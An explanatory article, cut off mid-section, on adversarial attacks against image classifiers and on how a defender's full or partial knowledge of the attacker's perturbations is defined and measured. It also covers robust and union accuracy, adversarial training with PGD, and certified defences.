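# Full and partial knowledge of the adversary's perturbations in adversarial machine learning

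## What are adversarial perturbations, and how is defence against them measured?

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. One common attack on an image classifier changes a picture slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. Anyone who builds a defence has to decide which perturbations it should withstand, and may know the adversary's perturbations exactly or only roughly. Dai and Mittal (2022), in *Learner Knowledge Levels in Adversarial Machine Learning*, named these two situations full knowledge and partial knowledge.

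The attack is older than modern image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions work from 2004 on fooling the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two teams independently found a general method, which is to compute how the model's output responds to each small change of the input, then change the input in the direction that pushes the model towards a mistake. Later attacks used physical objects. One team put black and white stickers on road signs, and another printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition.

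An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A picture in CIFAR-10, the image collection that most of this research uses, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Below, x is such an input, y is its correct label and h is the trained model.

### The perturbation set

The adversary's changes must be limited, because swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog does not fool a model that answers "dog". For each input x, the perturbation set U(x) contains the altered inputs that the adversary may submit in place of x. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) write this set as N(x) and call it a threat model. They also require it to include x, so the adversary can always leave the input unchanged.

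Most papers define U(x) by capping the distance between the original picture and the altered one. This distance is an lp norm of the number-by-number differences between the two pictures. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the 3,072 squared differences. The l-infinity norm is the largest single difference. On CIFAR-10 the usual caps are 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity. The l-infinity cap lets every colour value move by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

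Neither of these sets contains the other. A change that moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 cap of 0.5. An adversary limited only by the l2 cap can move a single colour value by half the scale, which far exceeds the l-infinity cap. A change of the same l2 length spread evenly over all the values moves each by only about 2.3/255. A model can therefore resist one kind of small change and fail under the other.

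The lp limits have to be small. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) point out in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* that an lp limit lets each value change independently of the others, so a large limit would let the adversary obscure the picture with noise.

### Changes that lp limits describe badly

Many changes that a person would overlook have large lp distances. For example, hardly anyone would notice if a 32 × 32 picture with a black left half and a white right half were shifted one pixel to the right. The shift turns one column from white to black in all three colour channels, so the l2 distance is the square root of 96, or about 9.8, which is nearly twenty times the usual cap. The l-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible.

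Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, built an attack called StAdv on this observation. It moves pixels instead of changing their colours. Each pixel of the new picture takes its colour from a slightly displaced point in the old one, blending the four nearest pixels where that point falls between them. The attack searches for displacements that produce the wrong label while neighbouring pixels move nearly together, so that the picture bends smoothly. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 99.56% of the time against a network with 93.16% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 participants pairs of larger photographs, an original beside its altered version, for two seconds. The participants picked the altered one as more realistic in 47% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

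ReColorAdv, which later papers shorten to ReColor, changes an image's colours. Laidlaw and Feizi let the adversary choose a single function that maps every colour to a new colour, and apply it to the whole image. Pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour, so outlines and shading survive, and viewers tolerate a larger shift than they would if each pixel changed separately. The attack limits how much any colour can change and penalises functions that shift similar colours in different directions. It cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to 3.0%.

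If the lp cap were raised enough for the set to include shifts and recolourings, the set would include pictures that no person could recognise. Real adversaries also have no reason to stay within a norm bound. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without optimising anything.

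### The game between defender and adversary

Dai and Mittal describe attack and defence as a game in which the defender, whom they call the learner, moves first by choosing a learning algorithm A. The algorithm takes training data D and a knowledge set K and produces a trained model, h = A(D, K). K contains the attack procedures, or approximations of them, that the defender may use in training.

The adversary moves second and picks an attack procedure P. This procedure takes an input x, its label y and the finished model h, and returns an altered input P(x, y, h) from the perturbation set. Dai and Mittal give the example of the l2 attack with bound 0.5, which returns the input on which h does worst among all those less than 0.5 from x. The adversary may also know which algorithm A the defender used.

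Then comes the test. The adversary alters fresh examples with P, and the model's score is its expected loss on them,

E[ ℓ(h(P(x, y, h)), y) ],

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over examples drawn from the data distribution. The defender wants this average to be small. K is the only place where information about the attack enters training, so the difference between full and partial knowledge comes down to what K contains.

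The adversary in this game does not alter D and can only change inputs at test time. Inserting or relabelling training examples is a poisoning attack, which Vassilev and colleagues class as an attack on the training stage, separate from evasion attacks, which alter inputs to a deployed model. Poisoning has its own defences, such as screening the training data, and a perfect description of U(x) would not stop it.

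### Robust risk and three kinds of accuracy

If the adversary always finds the most damaging member of the perturbation set, the expected loss becomes the robust risk, which Dai and colleagues call adversarial risk:

R(h) = E[ max over x′ in U(x) of ℓ(h(x′), y) ].

R(h) is the highest loss that any permitted change to an example can cause, averaged over examples. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R(h) is the share of examples for which at least one permitted change makes the model give a wrong label.

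An exhaustive search of U(x) is infeasible for a large neural network, so evaluators run an attack procedure and count its successes. A weak procedure misses damaging inputs and makes the model look safer than it is, so it is safest to read a measured robust accuracy as an upper limit on the true one. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and they cite a single paper that broke thirteen defences. For lp attacks, Dai and colleagues use AutoAttack, a package that runs four attacks and reports the lowest accuracy.

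Papers report three figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a given attack. Union accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every attack in a list. Here is an invented test set of five images:

| Test image | Unaltered | Under an l-infinity attack | Under StAdv | Right under each attack? |
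|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 3 | right | right | right | yes |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 80% (clean) | 60% (robust) | 40% (robust) | 20% (union) |

Image 5 counts as an error in every column because the model misclassifies it even when the adversary submits it unchanged. Of the four images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, it still classifies three correctly under the first attack and two under the second, but only image 3 under both. An adversary who can choose the attack for each image therefore succeeds on four of the five images.

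The robust accuracies against individual attacks set bounds on the union accuracy. It cannot exceed the lowest robust accuracy, here 40%. With two attacks, it also cannot fall below the sum of the two robust accuracies minus the clean accuracy, here 60 + 40 − 80 = 20%. The model's union accuracy equals this lower bound because the attacks fool different images. If the l-infinity attack had fooled image 1 instead of image 4, image 4 would have survived both attacks and the union accuracy would have been 40%.

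In practice, a model's average accuracy across attacks can be much higher than its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack. Dai and colleagues report results for a CIFAR-10 model that was trained on altered images and scored 86.6% on clean ones. Its accuracy was 38.8% under an l-infinity attack, 44.3% under an l2 attack, 5.8% under StAdv and 60.8% under ReColor. The average of these four is about 37%, but the union accuracy is only 2.1%. StAdv accounts for most of the difference, because union accuracy can't exceed the 5.8% under StAdv alone. The rest comes from images that the model classifies correctly under StAdv but gets wrong under at least one of the other three attacks.

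Even union accuracy misses combined attacks, because it applies the attacks one at a time. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining recolouring with small pixel changes can produce pictures that neither attack could produce alone. Suppose one attack may change each grey value by up to 0.03, and another may brighten the whole picture by up to 10%. Brightening can take two neighbouring pixels from 0.8 to 0.88, and the pixel attack can then take them to 0.91 and 0.85. The pixel attack alone could not change the first pixel that much, and brightening alone could not make equal pixels unequal. One combined attack of this general kind reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.6%, even after adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs generated against its current version.

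Besides CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as aeroplanes and birds, experiments often use CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and is harder. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A robust accuracy measured on one collection does not hold for another, even at the same cap. In experiments by Dai and colleagues with an l2 cap of 0.5 in both training and testing, the same type of network had a robust accuracy of 66.65% on CIFAR-10 and 84.99% on ImageNette, though its clean accuracy was close to 89% on both. This is probably because ImageNet photographs have far more pixels, so the same l2 cap allows much less change per pixel.

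### What the attacker knows and what the defender knows

Before Dai and Mittal applied the word "knowledge" to the defender, it was already an established term in this field for what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data, a black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs, and a gray-box attacker is anywhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues say that a white-box attacker has "full knowledge" of the system, the same phrase that Dai and Mittal use for a defender who has the true attack procedure.

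These two questions are independent. A defender may know that the adversary will stay within 8/255 in l-infinity while the adversary knows nothing about the model. Or the adversary may have a copy of the model and use a kind of perturbation the defender never considered, which is the worst case for the defender. The game allows both a white-box P, which uses the internals of h, and a black-box P, which uses only h's outputs.

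*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a verifier, a second network trained to catch inputs that fool a classifier. It was trained on l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, and the attackers knew the verifier and targeted it directly. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of the altered images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier under an l-infinity attack, compared with about 96% under an l2 attack. The attackers had the same knowledge of the system in both tests, but only the l-infinity attack matched the verifier's training. The difference can't be attributed to this mismatch alone, because the l2 attack had a budget of 3.0, well above the l2 norm of 1.74 that an 8/255 change can reach. On STL-10, another image collection, the l2 attack did worse than the l-infinity one, so a mismatch does not always favour the attacker.

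Current taxonomies cover only the attacker's side. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their taxonomy has no category for what the defender knows about the attack. They touch on this knowledge only in passing, for instance when they mention that randomized smoothing, which takes the most likely prediction under random noise, provably protects against l2 attacks. The recent surveys that Vashagh and Razavi-Far summarise sort attacks in much the same way and group defences by strategy. Readers usually have to work out how much a defender assumed about the adversary from the details of the training.

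## What separates full from partial knowledge of the perturbation?

In Dai and Mittal's game, the knowledge set K contains everything the defender knows about the attack. A defender has full knowledge if K contains P, the adversary's true attack procedure, and partial knowledge if K contains only approximations of P, each written P′. The adversary uses P at test time in both cases, so a defender with partial knowledge trains only on approximations of the attack it will face.

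Dai and Mittal describe full knowledge as "unlimited access to the true perturbation function used by the adversary". The defender can work from the formula for this function, P, as certified defences do when they prove that no change within a given lp limit will alter a prediction. The defender can also query P by submitting any input x and any model h and getting back the altered input. Adversarial training needs only queries, which supply the altered images it trains on. Dai and Mittal therefore place most existing defences under full knowledge.

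They added a second level because the perturbations people care about most have no formula. The owner of an image classifier wants it to withstand every change too slight for a person to notice, but nobody knows how to define "too slight to notice" mathematically, and measuring perceptual distance is a research area of its own. The defender therefore has to train on a stand-in. Under partial knowledge, the defender can use that stand-in without restriction, either by knowing the exact formula of every P′ in K or by querying it at will.

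Dai and Mittal presented the paper as a "Blue Sky Idea" at a 2022 workshop. It has no theorems or experiments, and its brief definitions leave several cases open.

### Two examples of a knowledge set

Dai and Mittal's first example of partial knowledge is the family of all lp attacks with one radius δ:

Knowledge of the perturbation is partial if, for example, the learner knows that the adversary picks the x′ within distance δ of x that maximises the loss, but doesn't know which p defines the distance. The possible perturbations then form the set K = { P′ : P′(x, y, h) = the x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p < δ that maximises ℓ(h(x′), y), for some p > 0 }.

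The lp length of a given change never increases as p increases, so at a fixed radius the perturbation set for a small p lies inside the set for any larger p. A model that withstands every l-infinity change below δ therefore withstands every change in this family. The family would contain real alternatives only if each norm had its own radius, as in the usual CIFAR-10 caps.

The other example is a noisy copy of the true attack, P′ = P + Δ, where Δ is normally distributed noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. On a CIFAR-10 picture with colour values from 0 to 1, such noise has a typical l2 length of √3072, or about 55, which would hide a perturbation of length 0.5. The example makes more sense if the noise is scaled down.

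If every query to this approximation draws fresh noise, a defender with unlimited queries can come close to full knowledge of P by repeating each query and averaging the answers, which cancels the noise. At variance 1, about 65,000 repetitions would bring the typical error in each colour value down to 1/255.

### Hard cases

Suppose a defender has captured the adversary's attack program and can run it on any image and any model, but can't read its code. Dai and Mittal say in one place that a defender with full knowledge knows the adversary's exact constraints, which this defender doesn't. But they also count adversarial training as full knowledge solely because it uses queries, so the captured program should be enough for full knowledge. A folder of altered images from past attacks would not be enough, because the adversary made them to fool an older model, and training needs new ones for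 each version of the model. Dai and Mittal place a defender who has approximations plus a limited number of queries to P between the two levels.

Such a program is hard to obtain for the perturbations that motivated the distinction. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, point out that whoever programs a perfect attack still has to specify the perturbation set inside it. Nobody can do that for imperceptible changes. People can, however, look at one altered picture and judge whether the change is visible. That judgment gives information about the perturbation set, but it isn't an attack procedure and doesn't obviously fit the 2022 definitions.

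A defender might know that the adversary uses an l2 attack but not know the radius. K might then contain one l2 attack for each plausible radius. Since each l2 set lies inside every larger one, the defender can train against the largest and cover the rest. But this caution can reduce accuracy. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, cite earlier findings that training for robustness to an unsuitable type of perturbation easily lowers accuracy.

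If the true radius is larger than any on the list, K does not contain P and the defender has partial knowledge, however small the difference. In *MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark that tests defences against many attacks, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) give the example of a defender who prepares for l2 changes up to 0.50 and meets changes up to 0.51. They want accuracy to fall only slightly in such cases. Under the 2022 definitions, this defender has the same level of knowledge as one who prepared for l2 changes and meets StAdv, the attack that shifts pixels.

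A list of candidates can also include the true P by luck. Suppose K is the lp family above and the adversary uses its l2 member. K then contains P, which is the condition for full knowledge, yet Dai and Mittal give this same K as an example of partial knowledge. Whether the defender's knowledge counts as full or partial therefore depends on whether K contains P, which the defender can't check.

Having the true attack on the list doesn't always help, either. In a simple example, inputs lie on a number line, with class A at 0 and class B at 1. One candidate adversary can move only the A input, anywhere up to 0.8, and the other can move only the B input, anywhere down to 0.2. A classifier can resist the first with a boundary at 0.9 or the second with a boundary at 0.1, but no classifier can resist both, because an input at 0.5 might have come from either class. The defender can't tell from unaltered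 training data which adversary is real, and so has to guess. Lechner and colleagues make the general point that if the candidates call for conflicting classifiers, a defender who learns only from samples can't succeed against all of them.

They propose a separate name for this position. A perturbation set is *known* if there is a single candidate, *unknown* if every possible set is a candidate, and *uncertain* if the true set belongs to a smaller class, such as balls of unknown norm or radius. These terms handle the unknown radius and the lucky list better than the 2022 pair does, but they require a guarantee that the true set is in the class, which someone defending against imperceptible changes does not have.

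### A known perturbation set and an unfamiliar algorithm

A defender may know which altered inputs the adversary can submit but not how the adversary will search among them. In Dai and Mittal's l2 example, knowing the set of inputs is enough to know P, because P always returns the most damaging input in the set. Practical attacks only approximate that search, and there are many of them. If P is one particular search algorithm and K does not include it, the defender has partial knowledge under the definition.

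In principle this kind of ignorance is harmless. Every algorithm that stays inside the perturbation set satisfies

E[ ℓ(h(P(x, y, h)), y) ] ≤ R(h),

because the robust risk R(h) already assumes the worst permitted input for each example. A defender who has made R(h) small doesn't need to know which algorithm the adversary will run. Ignorance of the perturbation set is different, since the adversary may then submit inputs that R(h) never counted.

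Papers on defences often fail to distinguish these two kinds of ignorance. In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) place a second network in front of an image classifier to estimate the adversary's perturbation and subtract it. They train this network on the output of two attacks, PGD and DIM. PGD changes the image in small steps that increase the classifier's loss, and DIM does much the same but randomly transforms the image at each step. They vary the l-infinity limit on the perturbation at random between 4/255 and 12/255.

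Liu and colleagues then test against four "unknown types" of attack: single-step FGSM and multi-step BIM, UPGD and VNIM. None of the four appeared in training, but all stay within an l-infinity limit of 8/255, well inside the range that training covered. On CIFAR-10, the defended classifier averaged 95.03% accuracy under these attacks, compared with 95.37% on clean images.

The unfamiliar algorithms seem to have added no difficulty. The attackers in these tests worked without the defence network and computed their perturbations on an undefended classifier, the substitute. When the substitute was the very ResNet-34 network that the defence protects, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

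| Attack algorithm | In training? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | yes | 94.36% |
| DIM | yes | 94.98% |
| FGSM | no | 95.22% |
| BIM | no | 95.42% |

The choice of substitute mattered more. Liu and colleagues also trained a simpler version of the defence using perturbations from ResNet-34 alone. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its average accuracy fell by 7.16 points when the attacker switched to a network of a different design. The full version, trained on perturbations from ten networks, lost 1.69 points. The perturbation set stayed the same, so the mismatch was again in how the attacker searched.

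Liu and colleagues ran one experiment beyond the training range, raising the perturbation limit as far as 24/255. Accuracy held up somewhat past the 12/255 used in training and dropped markedly above 16/255.

Another of their experiments kept the limit at 8/255 but gave the attackers full access to the classifier and its defence. Accuracy under BIM on Mini-ImageNet was 71.45% when the attackers computed their changes on the same ResNet-34 without its defence, and 0.11% when they had full access. So for almost every image, the 8/255 set contained a change that defeated the defence, and the earlier attacks had not found it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the failure and call it common among defences built for attackers without access. The high scores against "unknown" attacks measured resistance to particular searches, while R(h) for the 8/255 set was close to its maximum.

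### "Unknown" sets that the defender can query

Montasser and colleagues use "unknown" in another sense. Their learner has no explicit description of the perturbation set and relies on an attack oracle, a black box that takes a model and a labelled example. A perfect oracle either returns a permitted perturbation of the example that the model misclassifies or confirms that none exists. They prove what a learner can achieve with such queries and how many it needs.

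Dai and Mittal count unlimited queries to the true attack as full knowledge, so Montasser and colleagues' work on learning from a perfect oracle should fall in that category. But Dai and Mittal classify it as partial knowledge. They say that Montasser and colleagues learn from P′, an approximation of the adversary's true perturbations P, and show that the model withstands attacks generated with P′, which leaves its performance against P unclear.

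That description fits only part of the work, because Montasser and colleagues also study an imperfect oracle, an attack program that sometimes misses inputs that would fool the model. The guarantee then covers only future attacks by the same program, rather than the whole perturbation set as it does with a perfect oracle. In the same year as the workshop paper, its two authors and others, in a paper led by Dai, described Montasser and colleagues' work as learning with oracle access to the adversary, which is full knowledge by the workshop paper's definition.

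An attack program's imperfection doesn't determine whether a defender's knowledge is full or partial. PGD, the usual choice for adversarial training, also misses inputs that would fool the model. If that made a defender's knowledge partial, most adversarial training would count as using partial knowledge. Montasser and colleagues observe that adversarial training uses no explicit knowledge of the perturbation set, only an algorithm that someone has written for that set.

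Montasser and colleagues classify the defender's knowledge by whether the defender can describe the perturbation set, while Dai and Mittal classify it by whether the defender has access to the true attack in any form. A defender with only a perfect oracle therefore faces an unknown set in Montasser and colleagues' terms but has full knowledge in Dai and Mittal's.

### Foreseen and unforeseen adversaries

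In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai and colleagues compare the perturbation set used in training, called the source (S), with the set the adversary uses at test time, called the target (T). An adversary is foreseen if T(x) lies inside or equals S(x) for almost every input x, and unforeseen if T(x) strictly contains S(x) for almost every x.

For a foreseen adversary, the robust risk on S is at least as high as the risk on T, so a defender who gets the risk on S below some level also gets the risk on T below it. A defender who trains against the largest plausible radius is therefore safe without knowing the true one. For an unforeseen adversary, the risk on T is at least as high as the risk on S, and the definition doesn't limit how much higher it can be.

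Many papers use "unforeseen" more loosely. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) applies it to attacks that the model did not encounter in training. According to Dai and colleagues, that paper was the first to use the term, and later papers followed it without requiring the new attack to be stronger than the old one. One well-known defence trains on a perceptual attack, which limits changes by a distance computed inside a trained neural network, and was tested on l2, l-infinity, recolouring and pixel-shifting attacks not used in training. Dai and colleagues object that the perceptual attack was the strongest of these attacks and that its perturbation set already contains much of theirs.

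The formal definitions also leave a gap, because two sets can overlap without either containing the other. For example, one of the most common experiments in the field trains on l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and tests on l2 changes of up to 0.5. A small enough change spread thinly over the image belongs to both sets, but each set also contains changes that the other doesn't. The adversary is then neither foreseen nor unforeseen, and the risk on T may be higher or lower than the risk on S.

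Dai and colleagues avoid the gap by testing on the union of the source and the new attack. The union always contains the source, so the adversary is unforeseen as long as the new attack adds anything. But a union score can hide how well the model does against the new attack alone. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on l-infinity changes, had a robust accuracy of 47.47% both on the source and on its union with ReColor, the recolouring attack. ReColor caused no errors beyond those the l-infinity attack had already caused. The union score would be the same whether the network's accuracy under ReColor alone was 48% or 80%.

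### A third level, and the same cases under each definition

In *MultiRobustBench*, published a year after the workshop paper, Dai and colleagues revise the original levels by comparing the attacks that can occur at test time with the attacks the defender knows about. Full knowledge means that the two sets are identical, partial knowledge that they differ but share at least one attack, and no knowledge that they share none. Their example of no knowledge is a defender who expects imperceptible changes but faces an adversary who pastes a visible patch on the image.

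The revision reclassifies at least one defence, which Jin and Rinard published in 2020. Their method makes a network's output change gradually under random perturbations, without using adversarial examples. Dai and Mittal had classed it as partial knowledge, but *MultiRobustBench* lists it under no knowledge.

The table also leaves out approximation. An attack matches only if it appears on both lists, and a similar attack doesn't count. The table applies each definition literally and assumes the adversary can use only the attacks shown.

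| Defender trains against | Adversary uses | Dai and Mittal | Source and target sets | *MultiRobustBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 up to 0.5 | l2 up to 0.5 | full | foreseen | full |
| l2 up to 1.0 | l2 up to 0.5 | partial | foreseen | none |
| l2 up to 0.50 | l2 up to 0.51 | partial | unforeseen | none |
| l-infinity up to 8/255 | l2 up to 0.5 | partial | neither | none |
| l2 up to 0.5 | l2 up to 0.5, or l-infinity up to 8/255 | partial | unforeseen | partial |

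If a defender trained for a radius of 1.0 and meets 0.5, the model is safe as long as the training worked, yet *MultiRobustBench* would label this defender as having no knowledge. In practice, Dai and colleagues relax this rule when they calculate one of their scores, treating a defender who trained at one radius as knowing the smaller radii too. A defender who trained at a radius slightly below 0.51 would still count as having no knowledge if 0.51 were the only radius on the adversary's list.

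Comparing the source and target sets is the most useful of the three for predicting whether a defence will hold, because a foreseen adversary comes with a guarantee and the other labels don't. However, both sets must be written down, so the comparison can't be used for imperceptible changes. All three also describe the defender's knowledge at a single moment, whereas Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, let the defender learn about new perturbation sets over time and update the model.

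### How close must an approximation be?

The definition of partial knowledge allows P′ to be useless. An l2 attack that is off by 0.01 counts as an approximation, and so does a stand-in that barely resembles the real attack. Dai and Mittal leave open which kinds of noise in P′ still allow a defender to become robust to P.

A simple inequality shows what an answer would have to measure. Let R_S and R_T be the shares of examples for which some input in the source or target set fools the model. Then

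R_T ≤ R_S + Pr[ h errs somewhere in T(x) outside S(x) ].

Any input in T(x) that fools the model lies either inside S(x), where R_S counts it, or outside, where the last term does. The inequality also holds when the two sets only partly overlap. The defender can estimate R_S in training, so the quality of the approximation depends on the last term. That term depends on the model h as well as on the two sets, so the same approximation can work well for one model and badly for another. Dai and colleagues propose variation regularization, a training method that is meant to make models behave smoothly enough that errors outside S(x) are rarer.

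The fraction of T(x) that S(x) covers is a poor guide to how much a model's accuracy will differ between the two sets. In 3,072 dimensions, an l2 ball of radius 0.51 has more than 10²⁶ times the volume of a ball of radius 0.50, so the smaller ball covers almost none of the larger one. Yet few people would expect a model's accuracy to drop sharply between those radii.

*MultiRobustBench* includes a score that comes nearer to the question. It takes a known attack P₁ and a test attack P₂ of similar strength, and divides the difference in the model's accuracy by the difference in strength:

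| acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂) | / | s(P₁) − s(P₂) |.

The score is the largest such ratio, and a low score means accuracy changes gradually. For attacks of one type, the strength s can be the radius. For attacks of different types, Dai and colleagues suggest using the lowest error that any model could achieve against the attack. But two attacks can be equally hard to resist and have nothing else in common, so similar strength doesn't make one a good approximation of the other. The defender would need to know the adversary's true attack to compute this score or the last term of the inequality.

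## What can a defender do when the perturbation is fully known?

Dai and Mittal describe two ways a defender can use full knowledge of a perturbation. The defender can query the true attack, as in adversarial training, or work from its formula to prove that a model resists the attack, as in interval bound propagation and randomized smoothing.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's aim as one formula:

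min over θ of E[ max over x′ in U(x) of ℓ(h(x′), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model h's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The expectation is the robust risk R(h), so the defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low even on the most damaging permitted inputs.

Since an exhaustive search for those inputs is infeasible, adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value rises. For an l-infinity limit, each PGD step is

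x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x′) ).

The step moves every colour value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. If a value leaves the perturbation set, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the set. Suppose a colour value is originally 120 on the 0–255 scale, the limit is 8 and α is 2. If the search starts at 123 and the loss keeps rising with the value, PGD moves it to 125, then 127, then 128, because 129 would exceed the limit.

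Training repeats this cycle:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Run PGD on each picture against the current model.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures with their original labels, and adjust θ to reduce it.
4. Take the next batch and search again, because the model has changed.

The third step might not lower the maximum loss, because adjusting θ can change which altered picture is the worst one. Danskin's theorem shows that the step does go in a direction that lowers the maximum if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly, but Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on altered pictures fell steadily.

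Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a perturbation limit of 8, so each update needed about eight gradient computations instead of one. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step version.

Training that used less computation didn't work at this limit. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM, which takes a single step, the network learned to handle the narrow range of pictures that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every picture.

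### When the search misses something

A defender who relies on queries learns only about the inputs the search finds. Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD might miss by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at different altered pictures with very similar losses. The team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a model that resists PGD would also resist the others.

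PGD can still miss a successful attack. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten "eight" that a small network classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found a version that the network classified as a "two".

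Training can also make the search worse. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together. (The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.) The networks learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and the l-infinity attack couldn't raise them past the threshold. The l1 and l2 attacks could, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so a gradient search couldn't detect that raising a pixel would help. This effect, called gradient masking, made the networks look robust until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that need no gradients, which cut accuracy to about 50%.

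### Training against several known attacks

A defender may know that the adversary has several attacks and know each one exactly. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives for this case. For n perturbation sets U₁, …, Uₙ, let Lᵢ be the highest loss that any input in Uᵢ(x) can cause. Then

MAX: minimise E[ max(L₁, …, Lₙ) ]

AVG: minimise E[ (L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n ].

With MAX, the defender runs every attack on each training picture and trains only on the most damaging result. This corresponds to union accuracy, because both assume an adversary who picks the best attack for each picture. With AVG, the defender trains on all the results equally, which suits an adversary who picks an attack at random.

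Tramèr and Boneh compared the two on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 4/255 and an l1 limit of 2000/255. The l1 limit is enough to move nearly eight colour values across their whole range.

| Trained against | Union accuracy |
|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 16.4% |
| l1 only | 53.1% |
| both, AVG | 59.4% |
| both, MAX | 61.1% |

The best accuracy a defender could have hoped for against both attacks was 66.2%, which the model trained only on l1 attacks reached under those attacks. Defending against both gave an accuracy about five points lower, even though the defender knew both attacks exactly.

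Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in a simple task no classifier can resist both kinds of attack. Each input has one strong feature that usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and a large number d of weak features. Each weak feature is random noise whose average leans towards the label by a tiny amount η, proportional to 1/√d. An l-infinity attack of size 2η barely moves the strong feature but can reverse the lean of every weak one, so a classifier that relies on the weak features fails. An l1 attack of size 2 is too small to reverse thousands of weak features but can flip the strong one, so a classifier that relies on the strong feature fails. Every classifier, including one that combines the features, has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

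MAX and AVG also need more computation with each added attack, because the defender has to run every attack on every picture. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes an alternative that draws one attack type at random for each training step. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) summarises another, MSD, which builds a single altered picture by choosing the most damaging attack type at every step of the search.

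A defender who fully knows each attack still has only partial knowledge of an adversary who combines them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model with MAX against l-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts, and its union accuracy was 65.7%. An adversary who split the budget between the two, using a smaller rotation and a smaller pixel change in the same picture, reduced accuracy to 56.0%. Mixing l-infinity and l1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

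### What a proof covers

The defender's other option is to calculate how the whole perturbation set can affect the classifier's output. This is easy for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and checks the sign of the total, called the score. For example, suppose a picture has two input values, the weights are w = (3, 4) and the score is 6. The label changes if the adversary can push the score below 0.

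An l2 change of size 1 lowers the score most when it points directly opposite to the weight vector w, as (−0.6, −0.8) does. This change lowers the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, the l2 length of w. The score is still 1, so no l2 change of size 1 can flip the label.

An l-infinity change of size 1 can move both inputs by the full amount. The change (−1, −1) lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, to −1, which flips the label. The classifier and the picture are the same as in the l2 case, and each change has size 1 in its own norm. The l2 proof is correct, but it only covers the l2 set.

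### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation extends the l-infinity calculation to neural networks. For every number inside the network, it calculates a range containing all the values that permitted inputs could produce. An l-infinity limit of ε gives the starting ranges directly, since each colour value x can become anything from x − ε to x + ε.

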